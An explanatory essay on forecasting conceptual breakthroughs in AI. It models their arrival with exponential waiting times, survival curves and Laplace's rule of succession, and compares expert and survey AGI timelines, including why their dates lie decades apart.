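# Forecasting conceptual breakthroughs in AI and modelling their arrival as random events

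## What a conceptual breakthrough is and how waiting times are described

Progress in artificial intelligence comes partly from spending on faster chips, more data and longer training, and partly from new ideas. Spending has grown fairly steadily for a decade, so people can extrapolate it, but it is harder to predict when new ideas will arrive. Many researchers expect the field to need more of them before it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes a "relatively broad consensus" that today's approach is insufficient and that ingredients are still missing. Forecasters' dates for AGI differ by decades.

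A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea that makes possible something that scaling up existing methods would not achieve, or would achieve only at far greater cost. Scaling means running the same method with more computing power ("compute"), more data or a larger model. Engineering means getting a given method to run well on given hardware. There is always more engineering to do, but Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that its gains are limited, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. A product release makes existing ideas available to customers, sometimes years later. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, five years after Google researchers published the transformer, the network design it uses, and most of those five years were spent scaling up.

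### The landmarks

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the essayist Scott Alexander lists the main discoveries that led to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots. The dates below are his.

| Date | Landmark | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | Programs could learn from examples, by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, where earlier programs needed hand-written rules. |
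| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron | Networks with a layer between input and output could represent relations that a single layer cannot, such as "one or the other but not both". |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | Networks of many layers could work out for themselves which features of a raw image or sound matter, a job that engineers used to do by hand. |
| 2017 | Transformer, LLM | Training could process all the words of a passage at once, and so absorb far more text and compute. |
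| 2022 | Training on human feedback (RLHF), chatbots | Human ratings of a model's answers could turn a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions. |
| 2024 | Chain of thought, test-time compute | A model could work through intermediate steps before answering, and spend more compute on harder problems. |

Some of these dates mark when an idea became widely used, which can be well after it first appeared. Researchers had published on learning from human preferences by 2017 and on chain-of-thought prompting by early 2022. Anyone who measures the gaps between breakthroughs has to pick one kind of date, and the choice can change the length of a gap by several years.

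Other lists differ, mostly because their makers chose a different threshold for significance. In 2022, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, reviewed a forecasting model whose makers counted every discovery at least as significant as the LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network design from the 1990s. Alexander's list does not include the LSTM.

### Why people dispute the boundary

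The "far greater cost" part of the definition is hard to apply because the saving from an idea can depend on the scale at which people use it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on both the transformer and the LSTM, which the transformer displaced, and compared how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the gain from the switch was about 350 times. A researcher with a small budget could therefore reasonably have called the transformer a useful improvement, while the largest laboratories could not have afforded enough scaling to do without it. The extrapolation is a long one, since their biggest model had 29 million parameters, which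 is tiny by 2023 standards. However, in a case-by-case comparison in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the advances with the most impact also tended to be the ones that depend on compute.

People also disagree about how much of the field's progress came from big ideas. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in training efficiency, roughly threefold a year, largely to "many incremental changes that stack up". Gundlach and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. They find that two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. These are the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. Their account has better support here because they ran the comparisons themselves, while Genewein and colleagues make their point in passing. However, it depends on the extrapolation described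 above.

Efficiency is also an incomplete measure. The Chinchilla correction scores well by it, but hardly anyone lists that correction among the great ideas. Byrnes, who warns that he is no expert on the subject, says that human feedback and long reasoning are changes one cannot really quantify as efficiency. A commenter on an earlier version of his post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected that one can, because a small model with such training matches a much larger one without it. The same commenter added that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had enabled models to do advanced mathematics and programming that were far beyond GPT-3 and GPT-4. The first remark fits the "only at far greater cost" half of the definition and the second fits the "would not" half, so here the two halves describe different effects.

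A breakthrough also differs from the ordinary development of what already exists. Genewein and colleagues reserve "paradigm shift" for dramatic changes, such as a completely new architecture or a new way of optimising a network. They use "evolutions" for problems that a large community is already working on, such as building models that keep learning after their release. They class reasoning at the time of use as an evolution, so they would not consider the last landmark in Alexander's table a paradigm shift.

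A sudden jump in performance doesn't show whether a new idea caused it. When reasoning models appeared, laboratories had within a few months begun letting models use more compute per answer, doing more reinforcement learning, and having models write out their reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an acceleration to around that time on most of its metrics, but there is no clean way to separate the effect of the idea from that of the extra compute.

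The same problem arose in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal record of how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record and found that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a LessWrong forum user, suggests an explanation that doesn't require a new idea, although the acceleration looks like the result of one. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the trouble and applied two years of "mundane" research and a stock of spare compute all at once. gw puts this forward only as the hypothesis to beat, but if it is right, the sharpest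 bend in OpenAI's record may not reflect any conceptual breakthrough.

"When will the next breakthrough come?" has no definite answer until someone sets a threshold for what counts as a breakthrough. A low threshold gives many breakthroughs and short waits between them.

### Arrival rates and survival curves

Once a forecaster has set the bar, a few ideas from statistics describe the wait. The arrival rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet (statisticians call it the hazard rate). The survival curve, S(t), is the probability that the event has still not happened after a time t. It starts at 1 and falls. When the arrival rate stays constant, the curve has a simple form, and the wait follows what statisticians call the exponential distribution:

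S(t) = exp(−rate × t)

The mean wait is then 1 divided by the rate. The half-life, the time by which there is a 50% chance that the breakthrough has arrived, is about 0.69 of the mean. It is shorter than the mean because a few very long waits raise the mean.

Throwing a die gives nearly the same thing in discrete steps. Someone who throws once a minute waits six minutes on average for a six, and has a slightly better than even chance of getting one within four throws. After twenty throws without a six, the average remaining wait is still six minutes, because earlier throws have no effect on the next. Such a wait is called memoryless, because its expected remaining length does not depend on how long it has already lasted. Among waits that can end at any moment, only the exponential has this property. Events that keep arriving in this way, independently of one another, form a Poisson process.

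Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, drew a survival curve from real mathematical conjectures. Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, collected the conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, noted when each was posed and whether and when it was resolved, and updated the list in 2020. They used a standard method that also accounts for conjectures still open. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted closely, which implies an arrival rate of about 0.6% a year. The sample has obvious faults. People may remember an old conjecture because somebody solved it, hard problems attract more notice than easy ones, and the far end of the curve is based on few cases.

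The close fit to the past also did not guarantee that the rate would last, because the half-life of 117 years comes from a period before AI could do much mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, stood for 167 years. That is unremarkable on Bergal's curve, where 37% of conjectures should last longer. But according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof in November 2026, within the same ten days as proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes and solutions to many combinatorial conjectures. So many results in ten days would be unusual at the old rate, at which a hundred open conjectures would yield about one resolution every twenty months.

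### Why chance alone can spread a forecast over decades

If forecasters knew that the mean wait for the next conceptual breakthrough was exactly 15 years and that the arrival rate was constant, the rate would be 1/15 per year. The chance of a breakthrough in any one year would be a little over 6%, and the probability of still waiting after t years would be S(t) = exp(−t/15).

The chance that the event has happened reaches 10% when S(t) = 0.9, which gives t = −15 × ln(0.9), or about 1.6 years. It reaches 50% at 10.4 years and 90% when S(t) = 0.1, at t = 15 × ln(10), or about 34.5 years. Counting from December 2026, the forecast would run from the middle of 2028 to the middle of 2061, even if the forecasters knew the arrival rate perfectly. If ten years passed without a breakthrough, they would have to make the same forecast again, with every date ten years later.

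The span between the 10% date and the 90% date is called an 80% interval. In any exponential wait, the 90% date is about 22 times as far away as the 10% date, whatever the mean. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18* gives the philosopher Toby Ord's 80% interval for AGI as 3 to 100 years. An exponential wait with a 10% chance by year 3 reaches 90% at about year 66. Ord may not have reasoned this way, but chance alone could account for most of the width of such a forecast, and uncertainty about the rate could account for the rest.

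Chance can make one person's interval very wide, but it cannot explain why different experts' central estimates lie decades apart. Two people who agree on the arrival rate and the other assumptions will give the same even-odds date, so experts whose dates differ must disagree about the rate or another assumption.

### A throw of the die or a due date

Many waits are much more predictable than this. Doctors set a pregnancy's due date at 40 weeks, and *Quantifying Maternal Health Using Digital Phenotyping*, a study protocol, reports that about 5% of people deliver on that date and 66% within seven days of it. If births came at random with the same mean of 280 days, fewer than 2% would fall in that two-week window. The protocol gives a range of 37 days for the length of uncomplicated pregnancies. The same proportional variation in a wait of 15 years would be about two years, whereas the 80%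 interval in the example above covers 33 years.

The arrival rate of a birth is close to zero for months of pregnancy and then climbs steeply, so elapsed time is very useful for predicting the date. Knowing the start more accurately helps too. *Gestational length assignment based on last menstrual period, first trimester crown-rump length* followed 143 women who were trying to conceive and found that pregnancy lengths varied least when counted from ovulation or implantation, the events closest to the true start. If a wait is memoryless, knowing when it started doesn't help predict when it will end.

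The central dispute is whether the chance of a conceptual breakthrough in AI stays the same however long the wait has been, like the chance of rolling a six, or rises with time, like the chance of a birth as a pregnancy goes on. People have tried to settle this with statistical tests on lists of past discoveries. Five overlapping views have supporters, and a forecaster can hold more than one.

- Breakthroughs arrive at random, so that the length of the wait so far gives little or no sign that one is close; Alexander uses a relative of this view when he gives a breakthrough as big as the LLM or deep learning a 25% chance within three to five years.
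- Breakthroughs come when their preconditions are ready (enough compute, data, tools and earlier ideas), and somebody who tracked those preconditions could see one approaching.
- A countable number of ideas is missing, each with its own random wait, which makes the total longer than any single wait but more regular in proportion to its length.
- AI will itself raise the rate at which ideas arrive, so that the gaps between past breakthroughs overstate the gaps to come.
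- Nobody can date a new idea in advance, a position close to that of Genewein and colleagues, who call it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts.

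## What experts forecast and why their dates lie decades apart

Forecasters usually predict when AI will reach a capability, most often AGI or something close to it. They seldom predict when new ideas will arrive or how many that capability would require. In November 2026, some forecasters thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive before 2028. A few months earlier, the median expert on a large panel had put it around 2050. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about whether AI still needs conceptual breakthroughs.

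### Where the dates come from

Katja Grace and colleagues have several times surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports their 2016 survey, for which they contacted 1,634 people and received 352 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 survey, in which the main question alone drew 1,714 answers. That question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

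The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. It puts the same questions to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The eighth round ran in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI. A system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

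The panel's date of 2050 is easy to misread, because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance passes 50% only around 2057, if one draws a straight line between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065. (This is rough, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

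Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later. Its AGI question has drawn nearly 2,000 responses, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

Some individuals have published whole probability distributions. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, compares several in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. They include forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting AGI soon; Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster; and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who expects AGI much later. Ord gave his own dates again in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026).

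| Who | When | What they date | 50% date | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace's survey) | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| AI researchers (same survey, other wording) | 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI as defined above, with most of the panel agreeing that it exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065, on the same condition |
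| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | 80% chance before 2100 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, by four conditions | 2033 | 25% by 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord | July 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 years to more than 100 |
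| Erdil | 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Earlier than his date in 2023 |

Kokotajlo's row is already out of date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave a 35–65% chance that AI at the level in his row would arrive before 2028. They all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. The other rows all predate the evidence that changed this group's forecasts, so the same people might answer differently now.

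### Forecasts of the ideas themselves

Hardly any prominent forecast is about a conceptual advance. The closest is from Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and whose median, according to Ord's Forethought essay, was 2032 for AI that can learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. Many researchers think this will take a new method, but Patel was forecasting an ability, and Genewein and colleagues would call continual learning an evolution, not a paradigm shift. Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance of a breakthrough on the scale of the LLM within three to five years. His forecast is about an idea, but it is one essayist's estimate.

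Researchers have also said whether they think new ideas are needed, without giving a date. In a survey of 475 AI researchers published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). Anyone who holds that view and also gives a date for AGI is implicitly forecasting when the missing ideas will arrive. But the AGI date doesn't show when they expect those ideas, because it also includes time for engineering, building data centres and so on.

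Ord links timelines to conceptual breakthroughs more openly than most. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord argued that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or middle 2030s, further conceptual breakthroughs may be necessary. This helps explain the shape of Ord's distribution, since AGI would come fairly soon if scaling suffices but could take very long if it doesn't.

One likely reason for the shortage is that there is no agreed threshold for what counts as a breakthrough. A forecasting platform can check whether a system passes a test, but people would probably argue for years over whether a new design was "a successor to the transformer".

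### Different definitions

People who say "AGI" often have different events in mind. The LEAP definition requires a product on the market at a limited price. Kokotajlo's milestone requires more skill, because the AI must match the very best experts, but a single system inside one laboratory could meet it, regardless of cost. Ord has in mind changes in the world at large. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that "timelines" can refer to, from the existence of a system with particular abilities to the death of every human being.

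Forecasters also attach different conditions to their dates. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's group decided that its dates would assume development "as fast as is technically feasible". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the members had not been clear about this before and had not all assumed the same thing. A forecaster who allows for government limits or voluntary pauses should give later dates than one who doesn't, even if the two agree about the technology.

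Forecasts also differ in which single number they use to summarize a distribution. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which AI overtakes people in that year. Many readers took the title for a prediction, and the group later added a note saying that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its medians were somewhat later. In a distribution with a long right-hand tail, the peak usually comes before the median. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance that the AI would have arrived by then.

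Different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, however. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their median dates were still far apart.

### How the question is put

Grace and colleagues found that forecasts depended heavily on wording. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when full automation of every occupation would be feasible. In 2023 the second date was 69 years later than the first. It should have been no later, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do all tasks better and more cheaply can do all occupations.

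| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Perhaps people who read "occupation" picture a surgeon or priest and think of reasons why the work would stay human, while people who read "task" think of something small and technical. The gap has appeared in all of these rounds, so it isn't a fluke of one sample. It is also larger than the gap between Kokotajlo's date and Erdil's. The 2047 date, when quoted as what AI researchers expect, is only the earlier of their two answers to nearly the same question.

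The same surveys show a second, smaller wording effect. Some respondents named the year by which the chance would reach a given level, and others gave the chance for a given year. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the second group's answers implied later dates.

Analysts then have to turn thousands of answers into one date. In 2016 each person supplied three points. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged the curves to get the published result. AI Impacts tries other methods on the same kind of data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Using a more flexible type of curve hardly changes the result, but taking the median of the curves instead of the average changes it a good deal. AI Impacts has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, so it is hard to say which date is right. It has moderate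 confidence in pooling the answers about tasks and occupations, and very high confidence that charts should show how widely individual answers vary.

The LEAP panel's questions have also had wording problems. In 2025 it asked people to consider slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for the end of 2030 and estimate what percentage of panelists would say that reality best matched each one. The Institute at first reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as a plain probability. Critics objected that the survey hadn't asked for a probability, and the Institute corrected its text, as *Introducing LEAP* (2025) recounts. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI. This objection is fair, since a person who expected much less progress had no scenario to choose. The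 panel's 2026 AGI question has no such scenarios, but it still asks about panelists' future opinion.

### Different models and different evidence

Kokotajlo's group mostly extrapolates from trends. One of its simpler models predicts when AI will be able to replace all of a leading company's software engineers. The model uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave Kokotajlo's median inputs as an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace all the engineers.

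Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months and gives a date of spring 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time that the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date would be late 2027. Kokotajlo takes 1.04 as roughly the lowest believable value for today's uplift. Starting from that value, growth at five months per doubling would take almost nine doublings, which moves the date to spring 2030.

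So quite large disagreements about the inputs shift the answer by only two or three years. To reach a date like Erdil's 2045, a forecaster has to doubt that the extrapolated quantity leads to AGI at all. This doubt appears to separate Erdil from Eli Lifland, a member of Kokotajlo's group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that a crucial difference between the two is how much they think benchmark scores reflect progress towards human-level AI. Two people can therefore predict next year's scores equally well and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

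Ord has a similar worry. AI systems keep going from weak to near-perfect results on one benchmark after another, but nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains after that, or ten. Ord also points out that the recent leaps came mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and a model can practise on its own. To learn to run a café by the same method, an AI would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. Kokotajlo's group would answer that AI doesn't need to learn such tasks first, because if it can do AI research, which involves a lot of programming, it can help to find whatever else is missing. A good part of the gap between 2028 and 2045 comes from this disagreement, which extrapolating past scores won't settle.

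Even people who share a model change their dates when they revise it. The December 2025 *AI Futures Model*, from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the version behind *AI 2027* had. The later date came largely from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

New evidence then led forecasters to move their dates earlier. In autumn 2026 the evaluator METR, some of whose staff had access inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Before METR's estimate, Kokotajlo, the most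 bullish member of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

Reactions to the report differed, and some people remain sceptical. Mowshowitz thinks that these revisions are in the right direction but that some people are going too far, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The LEAP experts answered half a year before the report, so their forecast of 2050 should count for less. Evidence in this field goes out of date quickly. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in December 2024 the median forecast of more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

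### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

The date also depends on who is asked. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Every forecast differed by a statistically significant amount between conferences. People at the conference on human-level AI expected it sooner and were more certain about it.

Enthusiasts may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of 2012–2013, for years a standard reference, had 170 respondents, of whom 72 came from a conference on AGI and only 29 from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors. Toby Walsh, in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), notes that the AGI group was the keenest to reply. Grace and colleagues checked for this problem in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar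 rates, so enthusiasm probably explains less of their result. It could matter a lot for the open survey in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The previous year's volunteers gave a median date of 2030 for machines that are better than people at every cognitive task.

Company leaders give some of the earliest dates. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at about 6%. A firm that needs tens of billions of dollars for data centres has an obvious reason to call AGI close, and *The Economist*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that some of the grandest claims come with "at least one eye on marketing".

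The leaders could still be right, even with a motive to exaggerate. They see models that outsiders don't, and people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to start such companies, which would produce the same early dates even if none of them exaggerated. Todd looked back over 18 months of forecasts and found the leaders only a little too early. It seems reasonable to treat them as well-informed optimists and discount their dates somewhat.

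### Disagreement between people and doubt within each person

Experts who disagree with each other are usually unsure themselves as well, and statisticians can separate the two. For a group of forecasts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central estimates

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty within each expert's forecast and disagreement between experts each made up roughly half of the total variance (the square of the standard deviation) across the panel's questions. Suppose that each expert's own forecast has a standard deviation of ten years, and that their central dates also have a standard deviation of ten years. The combined standard deviation is then about 14 years. If the experts came to agree completely, it would fall to ten years, a drop of less than a third.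 Most of the panel's questions were not about AGI, so the proportions for AGI may differ.

The three distributions from 2023 show the same thing for individuals. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would replace 99% of remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 2027, four years away, while Erdil's was later than 2045, the date he has given since. All three distributions had an early peak and a long tail, stretched by different amounts, and Ord points out in the Forethought essay that they overlapped a lot.

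The exponential waits from the 15-year example show roughly how much two forecasts can overlap, although the real curves had a different shape. If one forecaster has a median of four years and another has a median of 20, a little under half of their probability falls in the same years. The second forecaster still gives a 13% chance to the first four years. If the event happened after eight years, that outcome would fit the first forecast only about 1.6 times as well as the second, so the arrival date would do little to show who had been right.

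More recent forecasts still overlap. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo gave more than a 10% chance that AGI would arrive after 2050. Ord, whose median was eight years later than Kokotajlo's, gave about a 20% chance that it would arrive within five years. Ord suspects that much of the public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. One side stresses that AGI could come within a few years, and the other that it will more likely take ten or twenty. Both statements are true under Ord's own distribution.

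Ord concludes from this that nearly everybody should hold a broad distribution, because a person with a narrow range has to be nearly sure that equally well-informed people are wrong. He suggests that averaging the three curves from 2023 would be a reasonable approach. The argument is persuasive if the forecasters have seen roughly the same evidence. It is weaker when some of the curves predate important news, because averaging then gives outdated information the same weight as current information. Even with the new evidence, Kokotajlo's group gave no more than 65% to the years before 2028, which leaves at least a 35% chance of a longer wait.

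### How the dates have moved since 2020

Before 2020, forecast dates were not reliably getting earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in 2019 researchers resurveyed participants in Grace's first survey, and the year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving had moved from 2062 to 2076. In August 2021, Holden Karnofsky gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2060 and a bit more than 10% by 2036, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*.

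Forecast dates then moved closer quickly. On Metaculus, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. Grace's respondents moved their HLMI date 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. LEAP experts have changed their views more gradually. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they raised their estimate of AI's importance by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9.

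Kokotajlo's dates have moved both later and earlier. His median moved from 2027 to 2030 as progress seemed to fall behind, although the two dates are for slightly different milestones. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. The November revision followed. Until early 2026, Kokotajlo's and Erdil's dates had been converging, as Erdil's got earlier and Kokotajlo's got later.

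A long run of revisions in one direction can mean that forecasters are reacting too slowly to evidence. Forecasters who make full use of the evidence should not be able to predict which way they will next revise their forecasts, because if they could, they should make that revision now. The steady fall on Metaculus looks like a slow reaction, though a run of real surprises could produce the same pattern. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the people who shortened their timelines in November were making changes they should have made months before.

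The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed along with the forecasts. In an essay Ord cites, Helen Toner observes that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant something like 10 to 20 years, while people with "long" timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within 30 years, or perhaps even this century. Now a short timeline means a few years, and many who argue for long ones expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. Erdil's date of 2045 would have counted as a short timeline under the older usage.

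## The view that breakthroughs arrive at random

People who take the random-arrival view treat the next conceptual breakthrough as something that somebody will hit on by luck sooner or later, and they estimate its date only from how long researchers have tried and how often they have succeeded. Unlike forecasters who extrapolate benchmark scores or coding speed, they don't have to assume that they know roughly what stands between today's systems and AGI. They argue that people are so bad at telling a promising line of work from a dead end that a random process describes the timing about as well as anything else does, though hardly anyone thinks research is literally random.

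### Why arrivals could look random

Suppose 1,000 research groups are each pursuing a different idea, and each has a 1 in 15,000 chance per year of finding something as important as the transformer. Their rates add up to 1/15 per year for the whole field, so the mean wait is 15 years, and calculating this doesn't require knowing which group will succeed.

Breakthroughs can arrive almost at random even if the individual projects are not random. One group may be eight months from its result and another six years. By the Palm–Khintchine theorem, if many independent projects run on different schedules and each seldom produces a breakthrough, their combined successes come close to a Poisson process. This is why engineers can treat the calls reaching a telephone exchange as random, even though every caller had a reason for ringing at that moment. The theorem is probably the best argument for the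 view, because it holds even when researchers know what they are doing. However, the projects have to be independent. If all the groups are waiting for the same faster chip, many will succeed soon after it arrives, and the successes will bunch together.

Economists have modelled innovation in a similar way for almost fifty years, often as a patent race in which several firms compete to make the same invention. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) is an early example. In the simplest versions, a firm that spends more on research has a higher arrival rate, h, and its chance of making the invention by time t is 1 − exp(−ht). The firms' rates add up, just as they do for the research groups, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total rate. Hopenhayn and Squintani even assume that a firm makes no progress until its breakthrough, which comes after an exponentially distributed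 wait.

In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt applied the idea to a whole economy. In their growth model, innovations arrive as a Poisson process, and each one makes the last obsolete. A country with more researchers has a higher arrival rate, but the timing of each innovation is still unpredictable.

The popularity of these models is only weak evidence that breakthroughs are random. Doraszelski (2003) points out that the memoryless models assume an exponential wait, which makes what a firm has learned from past research irrelevant to its present efforts. In these models, a firm with ten years' experience has the same chance of success next month as a firm that started this morning and spends the same amount.

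Other economists have built models in which experience matters. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm's arrival rate depends on the total time it has spent on research. This can greatly change the outcome. If both firms would lose money by staying in the race until one of them made the discovery, a firm with even the smallest head start can keep its rival out. The memoryless version is much easier to solve, which probably explains some of its appeal.

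### When nobody knows the rate

The 15-year example assumed that forecasters know the arrival rate. They actually have to estimate it from the record, which for AGI contains only failures. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace solved the reverse problem. He asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

Let p be the chance of success in each trial, where a trial might be a year of research. The chance is the same every time, but nobody knows what it is. Laplace's approach is to begin by treating all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For any given p, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N, so after N failures each value of p has a weight proportional to that number. High values lose nearly all their weight, because they would have made an early success very likely. The chance that the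 next trial succeeds is the weighted average of p:

chance of success next time = ∫ p(1 − p)^N dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The first equals 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)) and the second 1/(N + 1), which gives the result. This is Laplace's rule of succession for a record of failures, and it gives a chance of 1/2 before the first trial, 1/3 after one failure and 1/12 after ten. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) offers an easy way to remember the rule, which is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then take the share of trials that succeeded.

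The chance of k further failures is the product of the chances of failing in each trial. Most terms cancel, leaving (N + 1)/(N + k + 1).

There is also a version for continuous time, in which a forecaster starts by treating all arrival rates as equally likely. (Strictly speaking, nobody can spread probability evenly over an endless range, but the arithmetic works as soon as there has been some waiting to learn from.) After t years without a breakthrough, each rate has a weight of t × exp(−rate × t). Averaging the exponential survival curve over these weights gives the chance of waiting at least another s years:

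∫ t × exp(−rate × t) × exp(−rate × s) d(rate) = t/(t + s)

This curve gives the breakthrough a 10% chance of arriving within another t/9 years, 25% within t/3, 50% within t and 90% within 9t. The 90% date is therefore 81 times as far away as the 10% date, compared with about 22 times when the rate is known.

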